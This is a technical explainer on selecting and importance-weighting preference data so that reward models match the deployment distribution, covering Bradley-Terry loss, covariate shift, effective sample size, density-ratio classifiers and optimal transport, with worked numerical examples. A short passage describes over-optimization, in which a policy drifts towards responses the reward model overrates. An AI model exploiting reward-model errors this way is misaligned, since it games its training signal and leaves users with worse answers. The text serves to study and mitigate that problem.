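# Choosing preference data for reward models by matching the deployment distribution

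## What a reward model is trained on and what it later meets

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers. Companies that train language models use the scores to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores stand in for human judgement, because paying people to read every answer generated in a training run would be too expensive.

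Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. A contractor's workforce or a language model may compare the responses, or a program may construct the pairs to a specification. The finished reward model then scores responses that a different model writes to different prompts, for users with their own preferences. If the pairs don't represent these prompts, responses and preferences well, the scores can be wrong in deployment.

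An obvious remedy is to choose or weight the pairs so that they resemble what the system handles in use. This has two problems. First, a sample that mirrors typical use contains very few of the unusual requests where a bad answer does serious harm. Second, the choice of pairs determines whose preferences the reward model learns, often without anyone having made that decision deliberately.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

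Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy moves far from where it started. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models often learn to output nonsense without such a penalty.

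RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as maths problems. The reward model is therefore used for style and for preferences that are hard to write down as a rule.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The score r is the logarithm of the strength, so the formula becomes:

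P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, their strengths are e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, and the preference probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and loss.

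Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force (0.27 in the example) equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so a pair that the model already gets right pushes weakly. The average counts every pair equally, whatever its topic, so the most common topics in the dataset will dominate the fit.

### Prompts, responses and labels

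The prompts, the responses, and who or what determines the labels can all change between a reward model's training and its use. The first two changes are fairly easy to study separately, as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) did. To study a change of prompts, the researchers trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, both labeled by the same annotators. To study a change of responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared under the dataset's original protocol.

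Labels are harder to hold fixed. Casper and colleagues report that agreement among annotators, and between annotators and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77% in three early RLHF projects. Instructions also differ between datasets. Annotators often follow an external rubric, but the 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who labelled the Community Alignment dataset followed their own opinions, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The same two responses could easily get opposite labels depending on which instructions the annotators had.

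Even a single annotator may not apply the same rule consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a dataset of human preference scores, where the same annotator rated similar prompts. The median annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, in more than half of these cases. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of the conflict may reflect real differences between the prompts, but probably not all of it.

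Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule that assigns their labels stays the same. New prompts and responses count as covariate shift as long as people would judge them by the same standards as before, but switching to annotators with different standards does not. Rebalancing old preference pairs can therefore approximate a new mix of inputs, but it cannot turn one group's judgments into another's.

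Covariate shift does no lasting harm to a reward model that can represent the true preferences exactly, because the model will learn them from any mix of pairs that is large enough and covers the relevant inputs. It can do lasting harm to a misspecified reward model, one that cannot represent the true preferences exactly however much data it gets. Suppose a reward model can learn only a single bonus for the longer of two answers, and people always prefer the longer answer to a history question and the shorter answer to an arithmetic question. The best-fitting bonus is log(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, if 90% of the pairs concern history, and about −2.2 if 90% concern arithmetic. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and more data of the same mix would not help.

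Real reward models are far more flexible than that. Still, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat misspecification as the normal case, and Casper and colleagues give one reason for it: a single reward function cannot represent people who disagree, however large the network is. A flexible model can also fit the same set of pairs with many different reward functions, which may give different scores to inputs that the pairs did not cover.

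### Two meanings of deployment

"Deployment" can mean the prompts that users send once a product is out. It can also mean the responses that the policy produces as training changes it. For the reward model, the policy's responses are the more pressing matter, since most of its scoring takes place during training, before any user has typed a word. (Some systems also use it afterwards, to pick the best of several candidate answers.)

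Training pushes the policy's responses towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. The preference pairs, however, contain responses from the model at the start of training. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model will typically be inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". The result is over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls.

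Ackermann and colleagues interpret this as covariate shift acting on a misspecified reward model. The reward model that best fits the starting model's responses is generally not the one that best fits the later policy's responses, so even unlimited pairs from the starting model would not close the gap.

The common advice is therefore to collect preference data "on-policy", which here means from the current model or its close relatives. Lambert calls this an important assumption of data collection but adds that the need for it is not well documented. Some of the support he cites is indirect, such as the repeated rounds of RLHF behind Llama 2 and early versions of Claude.

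A preference dataset can match deployment in its prompts but not its responses, or the reverse. It may pair prompts from user logs with responses written only by unrelated models, or pair fresh responses from the current policy with textbook questions that no user asks. Casper and colleagues write that feedback should ideally follow a distribution similar to deployment, but with more of the examples that are difficult for the reward model.

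### Selecting, weighting and labelling afresh

A developer who wants better-matched data can select pairs from a candidate pool (all the available preference pairs) and train only on those. Another option is weighting, which keeps the whole pool but multiplies the loss on each pair by a number so that some pairs count more. Selection is the special case where every weight is zero or one. A third option is to have the current policy write new responses and pay people to compare them. Only this third option adds information, because selection and weighting can't produce pairs about medication doses, for example, if the pool has none.

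The standard remedy for a policy that has moved away from its reward model is to collect new labels. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in timing: developers who relabel too often waste information in the labels they already have, while those who wait too long let the policy move into regions where the scores are unreliable. New labels are also expensive. Lambert's example of a smallish contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and has a six-week delivery period, and Lambert expects teams to throw out much of the early material. For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues propose weighting as a way to reuse old pairs without new samples or labels.

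The approaches mix in practice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined selection with new labels. They repeatedly trained a reward model, tested it on pairs that people had carefully checked, and searched a large pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong or judged with low confidence. They retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong verdict and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, for each correct verdict with probability p, so a probability of 0.73 would bring in three. Language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, with human-labelled examples as a guide. They based the selection on the reward model's mistakes on the checked pairs, not on any record of use.

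Methods that match training data to deployment need a target sample, a set of examples that represents the deployment distribution (how often each kind of prompt and response occurs in use). Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training pair by how much more probable that pair is in the deployment distribution than in the training distribution. Optimal transport measures how far the training set is from the target sample by the least total distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. An influence score estimates how the loss on the target sample would change if one training pair got more weight.

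### Training without a reward model

Much of the research on choosing preference data involves no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, put its popularity down to efficiency and simplicity, since developers need neither fit a reward model nor sample responses along the way. The loss has the same Bradley-Terry form as before, with this quantity in place of the score:

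β × log(probability of the response under the policy / its probability under the starting model)

Here β is a fixed number. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the gap between the two implicit scores is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 and the preference probability is 0.53.

In theory, under the Bradley-Terry model, the implicit reward in DPO is equivalent to the reward that RLHF would learn. In practice the two generalize differently. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The implicit reward models were less accurate when the responses were paraphrased or translated, which the researchers attribute to a heavier reliance on the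 particular words used. When the subject changed to maths or code, they did as well as the explicit ones or better. In the earlier experiments with Reddit and news summaries, however, DPO did worse than an explicit reward model on new prompts as well as on new responses.

Results from DPO are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a way of choosing pairs that improves a DPO-trained policy may not improve a reward model. DPO also skips the stage in which a policy drifts towards whatever a separate, fixed reward model overrates, so DPO experiments cannot show whether better-matched pairs would slow that drift.

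### What open preference datasets contain

Most leading developers do not disclose their preference pairs. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Public research mostly relies on open collections, the largest of which combine other collections. Liu and colleagues assembled SynPref-40M, with 40 million pairs, from more than 40 public sources whose licences allowed it. Over 99% of the samples contain text generated by language models, and over 95% of the pairs are in English.

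The table shows the percentage of prompts in each of six common tasks. The SynPref-40M column comes from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from Djuhera and colleagues. Both teams used language models to sort prompts into the same set of categories.

| Task | SynPref-40M | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback | ORPO mix | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 40.4 | 38.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 50.8 |
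| Coding | 32.7 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Maths | 7.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 3.3 |
| Advice seeking | 10.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Creative writing | 4.1 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Role playing | 0.37 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.1 |

Maths takes up almost nine times as large a share of the ORPO mix as of HelpSteer2, so these datasets cannot all mirror the same users. The way they were built explains the differences better. UltraFeedback took its prompts from existing public datasets, including TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The ORPO mix kept pairs whose preferred response passed a score threshold. TuluDPO, with 272,898 pairs, does include material from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, though its builders decided how much to include.

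Sometimes the mix depends largely on how many pairs each source happens to yield. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the sources of the RLHFlow mixture, a popular training set of roughly 796,000 pairs. UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of them, or 43%, from only about 60,000 prompts, because several responses to one prompt can form many pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety source, supplies 26,874, or 3.4%, and neither share is based on a count of what users ask.

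Dataset builders also create pairs that would rarely arise in use. For the 82,000 pairs behind the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the developers wanted bad answers from a strong model, so that the reward model could not simply learn to favour the stronger model's answers. They had another model rewrite prompts to be slightly off-topic, then used the strong model's answers to the rewritten prompts as rejected responses to the originals. In the more than 55,000 pairs of Code-Preference-Pairs, the rejected response is a program with deliberately inserted bugs. Such pairs may teach useful distinctions, but their frequency in the data is unrelated to how often a policy makes those mistakes.

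The labels also reflect how the datasets were built. Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, the ORPO mix and HelpSteer2 with a separate reward model and found that it disagreed with the recorded preference in 20% to 30% of pairs. This is not a rate of labeling error, especially since the scoring model had itself been trained on UltraFeedback, among other sets. Liu and colleagues found many pairs with extremely ambiguous preferences, so they prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those the annotator could not decide. They estimated that 73.8% of the pairs in SynPref-40M were low in controversy and 6.2% were high, and the highly controversial pairs had the lowest priority for human labeling.

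## Theory of importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution from examples of another. Let p(x) be the probability of a preference pair x in the candidate pool, q(x) its probability in deployment, and loss(x) the reward model's loss on it. The average loss in deployment is the sum of q(x) × loss(x) over all possible pairs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

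Σ q(x) × loss(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × loss(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the pool, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x). The weight is above one for pairs that are more common in deployment than in the pool and below one for pairs that are less common. A developer who minimises this weighted average trains the reward model for the deployment distribution using only pairs from the pool.

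### A pool with three categories

Suppose a pool has 6,000 pairs about everyday chat, 3,000 about coding and 1,000 about people in crisis, while actual use is 30% chat, 69.95% coding and 0.05% crisis. The weights are 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for chat, 0.6995/0.30 = 2.33 for coding and 0.0005/0.10 = 0.005 for crisis.

If the reward model's average loss is 0.4 on chat, 0.6 on coding and 1.0 on crisis, the plain average over the pool is 0.52 and the weighted average is 0.5402, which is the deployment value. If the crisis loss doubles to 2.0, the plain average rises to 0.62, but the weighted average rises only to 0.5407. The 1,000 crisis pairs have a combined weight of 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, so they count as much as five average pairs. This low weight matches deployment, where only one conversation in 2,000 concerns a crisis. A developer who wants crises to count for more has to choose a different target,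 such as one that reflects harm as well as frequency.

Weighting also costs precision, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to 17,810, so the effective sample size is about 5,615. If losses vary equally in all three categories, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 5,615 pairs. This figure describes only the overall average, so it looks adequate here even though the crisis pairs contribute little to that average.

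Weighting shrinks the effective sample size much more when the target contains a large share of pairs that are rare in the pool. If the pool has five crisis pairs among 10,000 and the target is 10% crisis pairs, each crisis pair gets a weight of 200, and the effective sample size falls to about 480.

### What the identity requires

The pool must cover everything in the target, because the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not. If the example pool had no crisis pairs, the weights would be 0.45 for chat and 2.10 for coding, and the weighted sum would omit 0.05% of use. Pairs that never occur in deployment do not cause this problem, since they get a weight of zero.

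The probability of a label given the prompt and responses must also be the same in the pool and in deployment, an assumption called covariate shift. This probability cancels from the full ratio only if the assumption holds, so weights on prompts and responses cannot correct for annotators whose standards differ from the users'.

### When weighting changes what the model learns

Even when both conditions hold, weighting may not help. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that in the large-sample limit the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, but equal weights are best if the model can represent the true rule. For moderate samples, the best weights fall between these two, and Shimodaira chose them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

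*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument for the second half of the result. For any single input, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A well-specified model has one parameter setting that achieves this for every input at once, so that setting minimises the average whatever the weights are, and weighting only adds noise. A misspecified model has no such setting, so it can reduce its errors on some inputs only by increasing them on others, and the weights determine which errors count more in the average.

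The earlier example of a length bonus shows both cases. With a single bonus for all subjects, reweighting a pool from 90% history to 90% arithmetic would change the bonus from +2.2 to −2.2. If the model instead has a separate bonus for each subject, and people prefer the longer history answer and the shorter arithmetic answer 80% of the time each, then with enough data the bonuses settle at log(0.8/0.2) = +1.4 for history and −1.4 for arithmetic, whatever positive weights are used.

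*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to finite samples. It proves that for a broad class of well-specified models, no method beats ordinary unweighted training by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if the density ratio has no upper limit. For misspecified models, it finds that weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases.

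Researchers disagree about whether large reward models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that networks with very many parameters are approximately well specified. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) argues that misspecification occurs in practice even with flexible models, and Ackermann and colleagues assume the same. The answer probably varies by topic, since a network may have enough capacity for ordinary coding questions but still miss what distinguishes good answers in a crisis.

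The choice of pairs still matters for a well-specified model, but exact matching is not ideal. The error rate that Ge and colleagues derived depends on how much information the training pairs carry about the parameters that matter for the target distribution. For a reward model with a separate length bonus for each of the three categories, their expression is the sum of q/p over the categories, divided by the number of pairs. The sum is 0.5 + 2.33 + 0.005 = 2.84 for the example pool and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for a training set that matches deployment exactly. It is lowest, at 1.98, when each category's share of the training pairs is proportional to the square root of its share in deployment. A set of 10,000 pairs would then contain 159 crisis pairs, instead of the five that exact matching gives. Exact matching includes so many coding pairs that extra ones add little, while the crisis bonus has to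 be estimated from those five. The additional crisis pairs help even when the goal is only to minimize average deployment loss, with no extra allowance for harm.

### Weights for responses that drift

The weights so far correct the mix of prompts. Ackermann and colleagues derive the weight for responses that have drifted during training. Take a pair with responses A and B, both sampled from the starting model. Its probability is the product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of A and B under the model that wrote them, and the probability that people prefer A to B. If only the policy has changed, the first and last factors cancel:

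w = [new(A) / old(A)] × [new(B) / old(B)]

Here new(A) is the probability of response A under the current policy, and old(A) is its probability under the starting model. A pair whose responses have both become twice as likely gets a weight of 4. If A has become twice as likely and B half as likely, the weight is 1. When the prompt mix has also changed, the two corrections multiply, so a coding pair in the example pool would get a weight of 2.33 × 4 ≈ 9.3 if both its responses had doubled in probability.

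Importance weighting requires dividing the current policy's probabilities by the starting model's. Weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO, weights pairs by the current policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the starting model gave every response the same probability, though they consider it a reasonable heuristic when the starting model is unavailable.

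The coverage condition holds in theory because a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, but the overlap can still be extremely small. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time), so its ratio is also a product over tokens, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such ratios, shows that the mean squared ratio grows exponentially with length if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed. If the mean squared ratio is 1.01 for one token, which is a very slight change in the policy, then it is 1.01^400 = 53.5 for two responses with 400 tokens in total, and 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size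 of about 187.

Ackermann and colleagues also bound how far weighted training can fall short with a limited number of pairs. Let N be the number of pairs, W an upper limit on the weights, C an upper limit on the loss and R a measure of how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. With probability at least 1 − δ:

excess loss ≤ 4 × W × R + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ))

The excess loss is the difference in loss between the weighted reward model and the best one in its class, measured on the current policy's responses. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, at least for reward models whose parameters stay within fixed limits. An unweighted reward model has no such guarantee.

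The second term is proportional to the largest weight, W, so doubling W requires four times as many pairs to keep the term the same. If scores lie between −2 and 2, the loss is at most 4.02. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.11 for W = 1, 0.25 for W = 2.33 and 5.5 for W = 50. At W = 50, the term exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also covers only the reward model, and Ackermann and colleagues note that a corrected reward model does not necessarily lead to an optimal policy.

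### Flattened and relative weights

Developers can make extreme weights smaller by accepting some bias. Flattening does this by raising each weight to a power η between 0 and 1. Setting η to 1 keeps the full correction, and setting it to 0 weights every pair equally. With η = 0.5, a weight of 50 becomes 7.1.

Relative weights replace the denominator with a mixture of the training and target distributions. If the target makes up a share λ of the mixture, the relative weight is:

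w / (λw + 1 − λ)

This can never exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 the ceiling is 10, and a weight of 50 becomes 8.5.

Either adjustment means training for a different deployment mix. For each kind of weight, the table shows the mix it would represent exactly in the example pool and the effective sample size.

| Weights | Chat | Coding | Crisis | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 30% | 10% | 10,000 |
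| Flattened, η = 0.5 | 47.7% | 51.5% | 0.80% | 7,911 |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 33.8% | 66.1% | 0.06% | 6,069 |
| Full | 30% | 69.95% | 0.05% | 5,615 |

Flattening multiplies the influence of the crisis pairs by 16 here, but only because the pool happened to have many of them. In a pool with too few, it would reduce their influence.

In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues combined the two methods, with η = 0.001 and a mixture equivalent to λ = 0.1. They acknowledge that this brings back some bias. An exponent of 0.001 turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so only the enormous ratios that long responses can produce would make much difference. The improvements they report are therefore weak evidence about the full, unbiased weights.

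The bias can sometimes be reversed. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the relative ratio, caps it, and converts it back to an ordinary ratio by solving the formula above for w. The cap rises with the number of examples, so the bias shrinks as data accumulate. The proofs cover a family of regression methods much simpler than large networks.

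### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Ackermann and colleagues' method needs the starting model's probability for every response, which they list as a limitation. The large open preference datasets mix responses from many models, often without those probabilities. For prompts, there is usually no formula for the probability that a user will type a given sentence.

A classifier can estimate the ratio from examples. The developer mixes equal numbers of examples from the pool and the target sample, then trains the classifier to tell which source each came from. If d is the classifier's probability that an example came from the target, an ideal classifier outputs d = q / (p + q), and therefore:

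d / (1 − d) = q / p

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses this recipe to learn control policies from partly corrupted data. In the example, 1,000 pool prompts would include about 300 on coding, and 1,000 deployment prompts about 700. An ideal classifier would therefore give a coding prompt d = 0.70, which yields the weight of 2.33. The target sample needs no preference labels, so a log of user prompts is enough to correct the prompt mix.

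Importance weights are hard to estimate for rare categories. A target sample of 1,000 prompts would contain no crisis prompts about 61% of the time, and the estimated crisis weight could then easily be zero. If the sample did contain one crisis prompt, the estimate could be double the true value.

Thin overlap is a more general problem. When d is close to 1, small errors in it produce large errors in the weight. For example, d = 0.98 gives a weight of 49, while d = 0.99 gives 99. If the classifier separates the two sources perfectly, every pool pair gets a weight near zero, and the few pairs it classified least confidently dominate after rescaling. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme version called a density chasm, in which the region needed to estimate the ratio has almost no probability under either distribution, so neither sample contains examples from it. *Importance Weighting for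 Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates relative ratios instead, because ordinary ratios can diverge where the training density is small.

A powerful classifier may also separate the sources by features that have nothing to do with preferences. If the pool's prompts were carefully punctuated and users' prompts were not, punctuation would determine the weights. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that these differences add variance even when the ratio is known exactly. They learn a compact representation of the inputs that predicts the labels, then estimate the ratio within it. On six synthetic and real datasets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared, although none of their tasks involved reward models.

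The compression can break the covariate-shift condition if the representation drops information relevant to the label, a risk that Jiao and colleagues include in their error bound. Sorting pairs into chat, coding and crisis is a very coarse representation. If the pool's crisis prompts came mostly from adults and the deployed system's came mostly from teenagers, people might prefer different answers in the two sets, and changing the weight on the crisis category could not correct for that difference.

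### A bound on reward shift

The largest weight is a crude summary, because one extreme pair can determine it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use the mean squared weight instead. Their bound on a policy's error has three terms: one for the limited number of prompts and responses in the evaluation, one for the way developers compute the penalty on moving away from the starting model, and one for reward shift. The reward-shift term bounds the gap between the policy's average score under the learned reward model and under the true reward function:

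reward-shift error ≤ K × √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution)

K is the square root of the mean squared weight, and the effective sample size is the pool size divided by K². In the example pool, the mean squared weight is 1.78 and K is 1.33. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's typical error in training is 0.1, its average error in deployment is at most 0.13, as long as the responses have not drifted.

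The same formula applies to crises alone. If the target consists entirely of crisis conversations, each crisis pair has a weight of 10 and every other pair has a weight of zero. K is then √10, or about 3.2, so the average error on crises is at most 0.32. In a training set that matched deployment exactly, crisis pairs would make up 0.05%, K would be about 45 and the limit would be 4.5, which rules nothing out because scores lie between 0 and 1. A reward model could have a typical error of 0.1 on that matched data and still be thoroughly wrong about crises.

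For data collection, Tang and colleagues conclude that developers can either reduce the reward model's error on its training distribution or collect pairs closer to what the policy now produces. They split K into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses because the two mismatches have different causes and remedies. The response factor depends on the prompt where the policy has moved furthest. They do not derive a rule for how many labels to buy. Developers also cannot usually measure the training error in the bound, because doing so requires comparing scores with a true reward function that nobody observes.

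The bound suggests that a modest number of fresh responses would help a lot. If 10% of the training responses to every prompt come from the current policy, no response can be more than ten times as likely under that policy as in the training data. The response factor is then at most √10 ≈ 3.2, however far the policy has moved from its starting point. Relative weights give a similar ceiling but introduce bias because they change the target. Fresh responses change the data instead, so they introduce no bias, but they need new labels.

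### Why weights can fade in large networks

A large network can often fit every training label, and in that case the importance weights may have little effect on the final model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers on 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs, with mistakes on one class counting up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most weights. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point.

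The same happened with BERT, a language model, on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its predictions took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle under the more extreme weights, while developers usually train BERT for three or four.

The effect of the weights fades because of the shape of the loss. Once a network ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin g, the logistic loss is roughly e^−g. Multiplying that loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256 ≈ 5.5. As training continues, margins grow without limit, so a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formalizes this argument. It also applies to reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss on the gap between two scores.

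Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the problem comes from the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced the loss's exponential tail with one that falls off as a power of the margin. If the loss is 1/g, where g is the margin, a pair with a weight of 256 needs a margin 256 times as large as a pair with a weight of 1 to reach the same loss, and this ratio stays the same as margins grow. In image experiments, their loss beat weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss, by as much as 9% in test accuracy. In their theoretical analysis, the weight that worked was about the cube of the ordinary one, so a developer who switched losses could not simply reuse the density ratio.

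Another remedy keeps the usual loss but adds L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that this restores some of the effect of importance weighting, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern in similar experiments. Byrd and Lipton consider L2 regularization an awkward fix because the strength of an unrelated penalty then determines how much the importance weights count.

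Weighting also works if training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. In their theoretical model, this advantage is temporary because weighting equalises how quickly the network learns each distinction, but the network ends up in the same place with or without weights.

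Developers commonly train a reward model for only a few passes, and preference labels are noisy, so the model will usually still get many pairs wrong when training stops. Weights should therefore have some effect. However, noise alone does not guarantee this. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the effect of the weights still faded because the network memorised the flipped labels. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises earlier work in which larger models responded less to loss weighting than smaller ones, so results from small reward models may overstate the effect of weighting on large ones.

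Selection avoids the problem, because a network cannot fit a pair that is not in its training data. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class changed the final predictions when weighting did not, and suggested removal as an alternative where data are plentiful. In the example pool, a developer who matched deployment by selection alone would keep all 3,000 coding pairs, about 1,287 chat pairs and two crisis pairs. That leaves 4,289 pairs, fewer than the effective sample size of 5,615 under weighting, and discards 998 of the 1,000 crisis pairs.

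## Theory of transport distances and influence scores

Importance weights depend on how often each kind of pair occurs, but not on how similar different kinds are. If a pool has no pairs about medication doses, weighting cannot substitute pairs about side effects, even though training on them might have much the same effect on the reward model. Optimal transport allows such substitutes, with a penalty that rises with the distance between the examples. Influence scores instead estimate how training on a pair affects the reward model.

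### Transport between two datasets

Optimal transport starts with a cost matrix, whose entry C_ij is the cost of moving one unit of probability mass from training example i to target example j. A transport plan γ_ij sets how much mass makes each of these moves. The plan must use all the mass at every training example and supply exactly the right mass to every target example. The optimal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

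distance = minimum over plans of Σ γ_ij × C_ij

The example pool from the previous section was 60% chat, 30% coding and 10% crisis, while actual use was 30%, 69.95% and 0.05%. Suppose the costs of moving mass between the categories are:

| From / to | Chat | Coding | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Coding | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Crisis | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |

Mass already in the right category stays there at no transport cost. The pool has 0.30 too much chat, 0.0995 too much crisis and 0.3995 too little coding. Moving both surpluses directly to coding has a cost of 0.30 × 1 + 0.0995 × 2 = 0.499. Moving the crisis surplus to chat and more chat to coding instead has a cost of 0.0995 × 1.5 + 0.3995 × 1 = 0.549. The distance is the lower of the two, 0.499.

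If the pool had no crisis pairs, the importance weight for crises would be undefined, but the transport distance would still be defined. The plan would match the crisis share of use to chat pairs, adding 0.0005 × 1.5 = 0.00075 to the distance. The total would be 0.367, which is less than before, so by this measure deleting all 1,000 crisis pairs brings the pool closer to deployment.

Finding an exact transport plan becomes very slow for large datasets. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard shortcut, which adds a small term that favours spreading the mass out. The Sinkhorn algorithm can then find an approximate plan in almost linear time.

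### A bound on the target loss

The distance matters because it limits how much worse a model can do on the target than on its training data. Suppose the loss changes by at most k for each unit of distance between two examples. Moving a unit of mass over a distance C then changes its loss by at most k × C. Adding this up over the whole plan gives:

target loss ≤ training loss + k × transport distance

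With a training loss of 0.40, k = 0.5 and the distance of 0.499, the target loss is at most 0.65. Kang, Just and colleagues (2024) use this bound in *Get more for less* to justify choosing data by transport distance. They note that models often reach a training loss near zero, which would leave the distance as the main term. However, the training loss of reward models usually stays well above zero.

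The smoothness assumption is hard to satisfy for preference pairs. If a reward model scores one response 3 points above another, its loss is 0.05 when the annotator agrees and 3.05 when the annotator disagrees. Two such pairs with opposite labels can have almost identical text. If the cost matrix puts them 0.01 apart, k must be at least 300, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Just and colleagues include labels in the cost, but their bound still has an extra error term, which is small only if nearby inputs nearly always get the same label in both datasets.

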